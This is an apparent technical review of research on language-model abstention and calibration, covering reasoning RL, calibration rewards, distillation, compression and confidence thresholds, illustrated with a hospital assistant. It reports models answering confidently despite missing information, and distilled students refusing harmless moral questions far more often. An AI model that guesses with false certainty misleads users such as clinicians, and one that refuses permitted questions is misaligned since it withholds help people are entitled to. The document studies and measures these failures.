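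A model can be overconfident and still decline a question that has no answer. In June 2025, researchers at Meta released *AbstentionBench* to test this directly. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, alongside answerable ones. Sixteen are general datasets, which the researchers selected from a shortlist of 82, and the other four cover mathematics and science. They made three of those four themselves by deleting the background information from questions in existing benchmarks. The questions fall into six kinds:

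| Kind | Why a definite answer is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows the answer | Is there life in other galaxies? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | How many eyes does the sun have? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who is Japan's prime minister now? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person | Which Beethoven symphony is best? |
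| Underspecified context | The background lacks a necessary fact | The nurse's question about a dose |
| Underspecified intent | The question has several possible meanings | What is the population of Springfield? |

A small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judges whether each reply abstains. It was right on 88% of a sample of replies that the researchers labelled by hand. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstains.

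None of the 20 models tested did well on every dataset. Scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Larger models were hardly better, and Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion weights scored almost the same on average.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. They paired DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, where their training had made them more accurate.

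These pairs don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, however. Both reasoning models learned by imitating another model's written reasoning, so their examples may have taught them to always finish with an answer. The judge was also checked only on replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and its error rate might differ for reasoning models.

Raising the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) improved its accuracy, but the model abstained less often on one set of unanswerable math problems and no more often on another. Changing the reasoning setting on OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. A provider that increases thinking time can't assume the model will get better at noticing missing information.

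Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage, gives more direct evidence about reinforcement learning. The researchers compared each checkpoint with the one before it:

| Training stage | Effect on abstention |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Better for most kinds of question, but much worse for underspecified context |
| Preference training (DPO) | Better for most kinds of question |
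| Reinforcement learning on mathematics and precise instructions | Worse |

The last row fits the incentive argument, since this stage rewarded only replies that a program could verify as correct. Supervised fine-tuning has no such reward, so the sharp drop in the first row needs another explanation. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuning examples included few questions with missing background. If so, a model could lose the ability to handle the nurse's question before reinforcement learning begins.

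### Reinforcement learning with and without unanswerable problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used reinforcement learning to train four open models on 40,007 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. All four abstained much less afterwards. The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, such as ones missing a necessary number. For these problems, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

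| Share of questions | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abstained, unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% | 0% | 79% |
| Abstained, unanswerable competition problems | 2% | 90% | 0% | 75% |
| Abstained, unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% | 1% | 70% |
| Right, ordinary school problems (GSM8K) | 90% | 85% | 83% | 79% |

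A small change in the training problems made a very large difference, but accuracy on school problems fell by 4 or 5 points. The change barely worked in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which reached only 1% on the competition problems.

The training contained only mathematics, which makes the 99% score on unanswerable factual questions look especially promising. That score should be compared with results on answerable factual questions, because a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100% on the unanswerable ones. All five tests of accuracy were in mathematics, so they don't provide this comparison.

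### Doubt in the reasoning and certainty in the answer

Reasoning models often write that information is missing and then answer anyway. Gu and colleagues measured this mismatch in one model, and *AbstentionBench* found it too. When the judge read the reasoning as well as the answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but the final answers were still definite.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models competition problems with no answer and told them to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The models did so in only 17% to 54% of cases. Otherwise, they either made up the missing detail, such as a delivery charge, or went back and forth until they ran out of tokens.

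Liu and colleagues then interrupted the reasoning at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had gone back and forth, it could abstain correctly when interrupted. Linear probes on the models' hidden states could also distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems, with over 80% accuracy for most models by the end of the reasoning. The researchers also asked the models to explain why each problem was unanswerable, and many explanations were correct. This is weak evidence, because the request reveals that the problem has no answer.

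The reward is a plausible explanation. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores only the final answer, so expressing doubt along the way doesn't lower the reward. If every training problem has an answer, the model is rewarded only when it moves past the doubt and answers correctly. It can therefore learn to treat "something is missing" as a step toward an answer. The recovery that Shi, Zhao and Song achieved with unanswerable problems fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others.

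Liu and colleagues also showed that a developer can reduce this failure without retraining. Their method monitors the model's hidden states for signs that a problem is unanswerable, then steers the model towards abstaining. It raised the abstention rate of R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 17% to 61%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell from 62% to 61%. The weights did not change, so much of the failure must lie in how the model acts on information it already has.

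### Rewarding abstention

The simplest remedy is to reward a wrong answer less than an abstention. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of +1 for right answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for wrong answers. If a group of replies contains only errors and abstentions, the abstentions score above the group's average and become more likely. If right answers outnumber wrong ones, abstentions score below the average and become less likely.

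For comparison, they trained another copy with a reward of −1 for both errors and abstentions. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four sets of factual questions, with documents that the model could consult:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstention scored as an error | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
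| Reinforcement learning, abstention scored as 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The third row shows the guessing problem, since the model became more accurate but almost stopped abstaining. Scoring abstention as 0 lowered accuracy by 7.8 points and errors by 28.9 points, which is nearly four fewer wrong answers for each right answer lost. A hospital would probably accept that trade-off, but a developer competing on accuracy might not.

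Penalties for errors can also be too large. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a model may learn to decline every question if answering them all would lose points on average. As the model answers less often, it produces fewer right answers for training to reward. The usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model, weakens at the same time. Within ten training steps in one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion weights was leaving questions unanswered that it could still solve. Che and colleagues recommend making the model always give an answer and a confidence level during training, and having the surrounding system withhold low-confidence answers later.

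### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use a reward of this kind, which they call RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and its reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. A model that is wrong with 90% confidence gets −0.81, while one that is wrong with 10% confidence gets −0.01.

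Suppose again that the model has a 10% chance of being right. Its expected reward is −0.63 if it states 90% confidence and 0.01 if it states 10%. In general, when the chance of being right is *p*, the best confidence to state is *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*<sup>2</sup>. Since *p*<sup>2</sup> grows with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence would earn zero, so the model can't gain by doing that.

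Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets:

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets, ECE | Other datasets, AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
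| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy by less than a point. Ordinary reinforcement learning also reduced calibration error on HotpotQA, probably because the model's accuracy rose towards its already high confidence. But the model's confidence scores no longer separated right answers from wrong ones at all, and its calibration error grew on the other datasets.

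Later work found that calibration rewards can leave much of the problem unsolved. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B. Its calibration error fell, but its confidence scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Before training, this model and two others gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model produces, so a model that almost never gives a confidence of 20% has little chance to learn when 20% is right.

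Wang and colleagues therefore add a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning, to teach the model to use the whole range of confidence levels. The target for each reply is the average of two numbers: the share of attempts in which the model solved the problem, and 1 if this reply was right or 0 if it was wrong. If the model solved a problem in 60% of attempts, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong answers 30%. This improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried. These results suggest that *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) is too pessimistic. It also found that stated confidence collapses to a few values, and concludes that no change to the reward can fix this as long as the model writes its confidence as text.

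### Whether the gains survive later training

A provider may add a calibration reward in one version and train the next version for something else. This is a concern partly because, in the Tülu 3 checkpoints, reinforcement learning undid some of the improvement in abstention from earlier training stages.

A model's calibration can also get worse even when it keeps its other skills. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B first to use software tools and then to answer science questions, with a method designed to preserve earlier abilities. The model kept those abilities, but its calibration error after the second stage was 0.513. The paper's proposed remedy bases confidence targets on the model's measured success rate, and preserved calibration much better through both stages. *Continual Calibration* (2026) found in three model families that repeated fine-tuning can make uncertainty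 estimates unreliable faster than it reduces accuracy. Much of that damage remained with each of ten methods for preserving accuracy.

Later training can also improve calibration. According to *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning restored well-calibrated confidence in a Qwen3-4B model that had already been through reinforcement learning. The effect of an update therefore depends on what the new stage trains, and a provider can't predict it just from knowing that an earlier stage rewarded calibration. A more direct test would be to train an RLCR model with ordinary reinforcement learning and then measure its calibration again.

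An update can undo trained abstention even if it doesn't change the weights. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer only when its chance of being right exceeded a threshold stated in the prompt. With the threshold at 75%, the model answered about 1% of questions, but it answered 93% to 94% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question. A provider might easily add such a line to a system prompt to shorten replies.

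### Have newer versions improved?

Some have improved greatly. A blog post that shares its title with the 2025 paper, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) | 22% | 26% | 52% |

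A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the older model, o4-mini, first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The newer model was also fairly good at choosing when to abstain. If it had known as much as o4-mini but declined questions at random, its accuracy would have been about 12% instead of 22%. Developers can evidently reduce guessing even while most benchmarks still reward it. But if each error lost a point, the newer model would still score −4 per 100 questions, below the zero it would get by abstaining on all of them.

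Open models haven't all moved in the same direction. Moon gave 500 short factual questions to several generations of models, first without a scoring rule and then with an instruction to abstain if the chance of being right was below 50%. The table gives the share of questions on which each model abstained:

| Older and newer model | No rule | With the rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B | 1% and 12% | 5% and 80% |
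| OLMo 2 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B | 6% and 9% | 40% and 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | 10% and 7% | 53% and 8% |

A developer who replaced Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3-8B and kept the same instruction would lose most of the abstentions. The abstention rates don't show whether the models declined the right questions, because every question had an answer and a model that knew more should abstain less. On unanswerable mathematics problems, Qwen3 compares well with older models. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-14B abstained on 54% of the competition problems, against 37% for DeepSeek's reasoning model built on an earlier Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

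Much newer models still have trouble with missing information, as Afrasyab showed by testing GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two other models on shortened health questions.

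## What a distilled or compressed model inherits and what it loses

A provider may also replace a model with a cheaper version. The company behind the hospital's assistant could distill it, which means training a smaller model (the student) to imitate the assistant (the teacher). The student has its own weights and usually less knowledge than the teacher. The company could instead compress the assistant by storing each weight less precisely. Either replacement may answer most questions as the old model did, so the nurse may not notice a difference until a question omits a child's body weight.

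### Three ways to learn from a teacher

Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write. Suppose the teacher is asked how many milligrams of a drug to give per kilogram, and assigns 60% to "15", 30% to "10" and 10% to "20". The student can learn from these probabilities, from the answers the teacher writes, or from the teacher's assessment of the student's own attempts.

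To teach the student the probabilities, training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{a} p_T(a)\,\log p_S(a)$$

where *p<sub>T</sub>*(*a*) and *p<sub>S</sub>*(*a*) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token *a*. The loss is lowest when the student also assigns 60%, 30% and 10%. If the student sees only the teacher's top choice, the loss is lowest when it assigns 100% to "15", and the teacher's doubt is lost.

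In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured the calibration of students with 198 million weights and of their teachers. The teachers were well calibrated, with calibration errors between 0.004 and 0.006. Students that learned the teacher's full probabilities were also well calibrated, but those that learned only its top choice were overconfident. The overconfident students' confidence matched how often they agreed with the teacher's top choice, not how often they were right. All of these were base models predicting the next token of ordinary web text, and assistants are often much worse calibrated.

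A company that distils a closed model may have only the model's written answers to train on. Over a very large number of questions, sampled answers would reflect the teacher's probabilities, but a student trained on one answer per question can learn to repeat that answer. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, found that this common practice makes a student's answers less varied than the teacher's. That would weaken any method that treats disagreement among sampled answers as a sign of error.

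Cui and Pei also found that students of the same teacher can differ considerably. In small neural networks that predicted house prices, this disagreement grew faster than the noise in the teacher's answers. A provider that repeats a distillation with the same teacher and method therefore can't assume the new student will behave like the last one. Averaging *k* teacher answers per question reduces the noise in proportion to 1/*k*.

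In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher assesses them. This lets the student practise continuing from its own mistakes, which the teacher's answers may never contain. Training often minimises the reverse KL divergence,

$$\sum_a p_S(a)\,\log\frac{p_S(a)}{p_T(a)}$$

which encourages a student too small to match the teacher fully to concentrate on the teacher's likeliest options. Some of the teacher's doubt can disappear in the process. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, point out that more of it disappears if training considers only the tokens the student actually wrote, because the teacher's probabilities for the alternatives then have no effect.

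The teacher's assessment can also be wrong. Zhan and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts by a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights. On one hard set of knowledge questions, the training signal favoured the wrong attempt for 60% of questions with a teacher of 8 billion weights, and for 66% with a teacher of 32 billion.

### Why a student can sound too sure

Suppose a student model can't distinguish two obscure drugs. Its teacher correctly gives the dose as 10 for one and 15 for the other, and adds "I am 95% sure" after each answer. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities will split its own between "10" and "15", which accurately reflects its uncertainty. But the teacher writes the same confidence statement for both drugs, so the student also learns to write "I am 95% sure", although its answers are right only half the time.

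A student model that imitates the stated confidence of a better-informed teacher will express more certainty than its own knowledge justifies. This can happen even if the probabilities it assigns to the answer tokens are well calibrated.

*The Illusion of Certainty* studies a version of this problem in which the teacher and the student are the same model. The teacher copy receives extra material with each question, such as a correct solution, an expert's demonstration or feedback. The student sees only the question and writes an answer followed by a confidence level. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's for every token, including the tokens that state the confidence.

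Let *μ*(*x*) be the student's chance of answering question *x* correctly, and *μ<sub>T</sub>*(*x*, *z*) the teacher's chance when it also has the material *z*. If the material helps on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mu_T(x,z) - \mu(x)\right] > 0$$

For the nurse's question, the extra material might be a note saying that the child weighs 8 kilograms. If the model is right 95% of the time with the note and 25% without it, a confidence of 95% would be accurate for the teacher but 70 points too high for the student. Because the teacher already has the weight, its answers also give the student no example of asking for it.

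The experiments used Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on science questions and on tasks that require software tools. These are the Qwen results for one of the two distillation methods, SDFT, and for the paper's remedy, CaOPD:

| Task and version | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Science, before distillation | 89.7% | 31.0% | +58.7 |
| Science, SDFT | 97.2% | 49.1% | +48.1 |
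| Science, SDFT with CaOPD | 38.2% | 50.0% | −11.8 |
| Tools, before distillation | 97.1% | 64.7% | +32.4 |
| Tools, SDFT | 99.6% | 67.6% | +32.0 |
| Tools, SDFT with CaOPD | 69.9% | 70.6% | −0.7 |

The paper concludes that distillation makes overconfidence worse, but its figures don't support this. Average confidence rose in all eight comparisons across the two models, tasks and methods, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them shrank every time.

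The evidence of harm is better for how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On the tool tasks, the chance that a right answer from Qwen had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.40 to 0.09 after SDFT, largely because almost every answer had nearly the same confidence. The other SDFT results on this measure were mixed.

CaOPD replaces the teacher's confidence with the student's own success rate. The student answers each question several times without the extra material, and the target confidence is the share it gets right. If it gets two of eight right, training teaches it to state 25%. Eight attempts per question were enough in the experiments. The rest of the training stays the same. On the tool tasks, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose to 0.56.

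The other distillation method, SDPO, raised Qwen's accuracy on science questions to 80.6% and left less calibration error for CaOPD to correct. Adding CaOPD reduced the error only from 0.157 to 0.141. RLCR, the calibration reward that Damani and colleagues developed, reached a similar error of 0.143 but an accuracy of only 65.8%. That was 8.7 points below the 74.5% reached by ordinary reinforcement learning, whereas Damani and colleagues measured a loss of less than a point.

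CaOPD also transferred only partly to new subjects. After training on tool tasks, the model had a calibration error of 0.358 on chemistry questions, compared with 0.599 with SDFT alone. CaOPD corrects only the confidence the model states after an answer. The assistant might learn to give a dose with 25% confidence, but it wouldn't learn to ask for the child's weight.

### When the teacher is overconfident

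Training a student on the teacher's full probabilities preserves calibration only if those probabilities are accurate. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, tested an overconfident teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on algebra problems with five possible answers. The student had only 86 million weights.

They also trained a probe to predict the correct answer from the teacher's hidden states. A second student then learned from the probe's probabilities in place of the teacher's:

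| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% |
| Student taught by the teacher | 48% | 26.6% |
| Probe | 52% | 50.3% |
| Student taught by the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% |

The ordinary student inherited much of its teacher's overconfidence, with a gap of about 21 points, compared with 6 points for the probe-taught student. This fits the earlier evidence that a model's hidden states can contain information that its answers don't reflect.

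The result has clear limits. Random guessing would score 20%, so neither student did well on the task. Average confidence also doesn't show whether a student was more confident when it was right. The method needs the teacher's hidden states, which aren't available for a closed model, and it trains the probe on the correct answers. Moon's results suggest that rescaling the teacher's probabilities with a single fitted number before the student learns from them may be a simpler alternative for some teachers.

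### Abstaining too little and refusing too much

Many distilled models learn to reason by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with ordinary assistants matched to them, at sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion weights.

One test used questions about events from August to December 2025, after every model's training data ended. Another used questions about whether the behaviour in a short scenario was morally wrong. These questions are harmless, and a model should answer them.

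| Share of questions declined | Ordinary assistants | Distilled students |
|---|---:|---:|
| Events after the training cutoff | 24.52% | 8.15% |
| Harmless moral questions | 0.52% | 32.00% |

Kini and colleagues use "refusal" for both behaviors, but declining to answer about unknown events is abstention. The distilled students abstained about a third as often as the ordinary assistants and refused harmless questions about 60 times as often. If a tester combined equal numbers of both kinds of question, the share declined would rise from 12.5% for the ordinary assistants to 20.1% for the students. The students would look more cautious even though they had become worse at abstaining.

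The students' lower abstention rate can't be attributed to better knowledge of recent events without evidence that they answered correctly. The ordinary assistants got only 5.22% of these questions right. AbstentionBench found a similar drop in abstention in the R1-distilled Llama model.

The comparison shows what could happen if a provider replaced an ordinary assistant with a distilled reasoning model of similar size. It doesn't show what the students inherited from their teachers, because it compares the students with ordinary assistants. Not every change was for the worse. When the prompt included examples of protecting private information, the students leaked it in 5.12% of cases, against 22.36% for the ordinary assistants.

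Kini and colleagues suggest measuring the overall difference between two models' outputs, as KL divergence, to warn of such changes, but their figures show that this can't replace specific tests. For a student with 1.5 billion weights, the divergence was 12 on questions about recent events and 357 on prompts that might provoke toxic replies. Yet across all the distilled students, abstention on recent events fell by two thirds, while the toxicity score rose only from 17.7% to 20.3%. Longer replies can increase the total divergence even when the behaviour that matters changes no more.

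### Agents and the calibration-transfer gap

Small differences between teacher and student matter more in an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps. A hospital agent might find a child's record, read the weight, calculate the dose, check for interactions and draft a prescription. If the teacher has a 98% chance of completing each step when all earlier steps have succeeded, it finishes a 20-step task 67% of the time. A student with a 95% chance at each step finishes 36% of the time.

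An agent can estimate its chance of finishing the task as it works, so that it can ask for help when the estimate is low. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, ask what happens when an estimator that is calibrated for the teacher is used on the student. They define the calibration-transfer gap as

$$\Delta = \sup_c \left|\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[Y \mid \hat{R}(h)=c\right] - c\,\right|$$

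Here *h* is the record of the task so far, *R̂*(*h*) is the estimated chance of success, and *Y* is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average is over the student's runs, and the supremum selects the confidence level with the largest error. Suppose the estimator gives 80% after a failed search because the teacher usually recovers from this. If the student recovers only 40% of the time, the gap is at least 0.40.

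The student can widen the gap in two ways. It may make mistakes that the teacher rarely made, which puts it in situations that the estimator's training data barely covered. It may also fail in familiar situations that the teacher could handle.

Checking the confidence of each step separately wouldn't reveal the whole problem. Lin and colleagues give an example of a task with two steps that each succeed half the time. If the steps always succeed or fail together, the task succeeds 50% of the time. If one step succeeds exactly when the other fails, the task never succeeds. In both cases, 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated for each step, but multiplying the two gives 25%, which is wrong for the task.

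The size of the gap is still largely unmeasured. Lin and colleagues found that none of the 120 studies in their core collection measured whether estimates of whole-task success stayed calibrated on a student's own runs. On-policy distillation might help because the student trains on situations it creates itself, but that is also untested.

Even without distillation, a model's estimates of its own chance of success can be poor. In one experiment, a Qwen2.5-32B agent answered 300 multi-step questions. Its stated chance of success had a calibration error of 0.125, while an estimate based only on the number of steps taken had an error of 0.046.

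### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also acquire traits that don't appear in its training examples. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes this effect, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and named subliminal learning. For example, they prompted a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too. The researchers found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

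The effect doesn't occur in every distillation. Cloud and colleagues did not observe it when the teacher and student came from different base models. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method of training adapters. If that is right, training all of a student's weights should reduce the risk. The paper's analysis covers open-weight models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

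In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), training a student on number sequences from a teacher with one trait sometimes also made the student more likely to show similar traits, which formed clear clusters. A tendency to guess might spread in the same way, so a provider that removes every overconfident answer from the training examples should still test the student for overconfidence.

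### Compression to lower precision

Compression changes a model much less than distillation does. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. Compression methods choose a scale for each group of weights and round every weight to one of the available values. The rounding errors slightly change the scores from which the model calculates its probabilities.

Such changes matter most when a decision is close. Suppose the assistant has a 51% probability of asking for the child's weight and a 49% probability of giving a dose. If rounding shifts the difference between the two replies' scores by 0.1 in favour of the dose, the probability of asking falls to 48.5%, and an assistant that always picks the more likely reply would stop asking. The same shift would lower a 95% probability of asking only to 94.5%, so the reply would stay the same.

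Consistent with this account, Proskurina and colleagues found in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (2024) that compressing models to 4 bits lowered their confidence in the correct answers. Confidence fell most on questions where the original model was already unsure, which are also the questions on which a well-behaved model is most likely to abstain.

Hong and colleagues tested the safety behaviour of compressed models in *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), using measures that included toxicity, privacy and fairness. They found that a 4-bit model could largely match the original, but compression to 3 bits often caused substantial losses. These broad scores can hide changes in refusals, so a provider should count refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately before and after compression.

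### Which of the teacher's results still apply

A student that matches its teacher's accuracy may still differ from it in calibration, abstention or refusals. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) proposes that developers publish a "Distillation Loss Statement" with each student. The statement would list the abilities that matter for the intended use, how well the student kept them, and why any losses are acceptable. For the hospital's assistant, the list should include asking for missing information.

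The evidence supports different treatment for distilled and compressed models:

| Result from the original model | Distilled student | Compressed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for questions that nobody can answer | Reuse | Reuse |
| List of questions the model cannot answer | Make a new list | Recheck, starting with uncertain answers |
| Calibration | Measure again | Measure again |
| Abstention rate | Measure again | Measure again, especially on close decisions |
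| Refusals of harmful and harmless requests | Measure both again | Compare both with the original |
| Estimated chance that an agent will finish a task | Measure again on the student's own runs | Measure again on the copy's own runs |
| Known faults | Assume they remain until tests show otherwise | Assume they remain until tests show otherwise |

The last row is stricter than the others because a well-calibrated teacher can have an overconfident student, so a good result for the teacher isn't enough to approve the student. A bad result for the teacher is still a useful warning, because Brown and Russell's student inherited its teacher's overconfidence, and other traits can pass through data that seem unrelated to them. If the old assistant often guessed a child's weight, the hospital should expect the smaller one to do so too, and test for this before nurses use it.

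## Why a confidence threshold fitted to one version fails on the next

As a safeguard, the hospital can also use software that gives each of the model's answers a confidence score, shows the nurse the answers that reach a threshold, and sends the other questions to a pharmacist. Wen and colleagues describe such thresholds as a common way to make a system abstain. But a threshold fitted to the old version can fail on the new one, even if it is more accurate, because the same score may now correspond to a different chance of being right.

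### Coverage, risk and the choice of score

A system's coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If it receives 1,000 questions, answers 800 and gets 40 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers selective risk if answers with higher confidence scores are more likely to be correct.

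The score usually comes from one of four sources:

| Score | How the software gets it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Combines the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer | A provider that discloses them |
| Stated confidence | Asks the model how sure it is | Only the model's text |
| Agreement across samples | Asks the same question several times and counts matching answers | Several times the computing cost |
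| Probe | Runs a classifier on the model's hidden states | Access to the model's internals |

The choice of confidence score can greatly affect how many questions a system can answer within a given error limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) fitted thresholds for Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, aiming for at most 10% errors. The system could answer about 85% of the questions with scores based on token probabilities, but only 5% with a probe trained to predict whether the answer was right. A probe may therefore be a poor basis for a threshold even if its signal survives fine-tuning.

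Confidence scores also catch some failures better than others. Wen and colleagues point out that it is hard to capture in a confidence score whether a question has an answer at all. A model that assumes a weight of 20 kilograms without saying so may be very confident in "300 milligrams", and its answer would pass the threshold.

### Where to set the threshold

The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points and an abstention earns nothing. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

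$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

This is above zero when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). To make the break-even point equal to a chosen threshold *t*, we set the cost at

$$c = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

With *t* = 0.8, a wrong answer loses 4 points, and the system should answer only if the model is more than 80% likely to be right.

Suppose the old version is well calibrated and gives an answer with 90% confidence. The answer is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = +0.5 points on average. The new version also reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time at that level, so its answer is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 points on average. Both answers pass the threshold of 0.8, so the software shows the nurse the new version's answer when it should have withheld it.

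Gaps nearly this large occur in current models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% for most of its answers and was right about 82% of the time. With a 4-point penalty for errors, such an answer earns 0.10 points on average instead of the 0.90 its stated confidence implies. With a 9-point penalty, which corresponds to a threshold of 90%, the answer loses 0.80 points on average but still passes the threshold. Across models from six laboratories, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%.

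### Shifted scores and worse ranking

A threshold can fail after an update for two reasons, and only one of them has an easy repair. The scores may have shifted up or down while still ranking right answers above wrong ones. Or the ranking itself may have become worse. To see the difference, take 100 questions and three versions of a model, each of which would get 69 right if it answered them all:

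| Questions | Old version | Shifted version | Version with worse ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Score 0.90, 45 right | Score 0.97, 45 right | Score 0.90, 38 right |
| 30 | Score 0.60, 18 right | Score 0.85, 18 right | Score 0.60, 20 right |
| 20 | Score 0.30, 6 right | Score 0.50, 6 right | Score 0.30, 11 right |

The software keeps its threshold of 0.8. The results are:

| Measure | Old version | Shifted version | Version with worse ranking |
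|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coverage at the old threshold | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Selective risk at the old threshold | 10% | 21% | 24% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Selective risk at 50% coverage | 10% | 10% | 24% |
| Selective risk at 80% coverage | 21% | 21% | 28% |
| Selective risk at 100% coverage | 31% | 31% | 31% |

Both updates more than double the error rate, and their calibration errors are almost the same. But raising the threshold to 0.9 makes the shifted version perform exactly as the old one did, with 50% coverage and 10% errors, while no threshold restores that performance in the version with worse ranking. If each error loses 4 points, even that version's best 50 answers lose 10 points in total, so it would be better to send every question to the pharmacist.

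The last three rows are points on a risk-coverage curve. To draw the curve, a tester sorts the answers from highest score to lowest and calculates the error rate among the top 1%, top 2% and so on. If the old and new curves match, the ranking is as useful as before and a new threshold will repair the system. If the new curve is higher, the system will either make more errors or answer fewer questions.

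The AUROC here is the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one. It summarizes how well the scores rank answers, but it ignores how many answers are right. A new version that is right 95% of the time and gives every answer the same score has an AUROC of 0.5, yet its 5% error rate is half the old version's lowest error rate in the table. A fall in AUROC is therefore a reason to look at the curve, which shows whether users are worse off.

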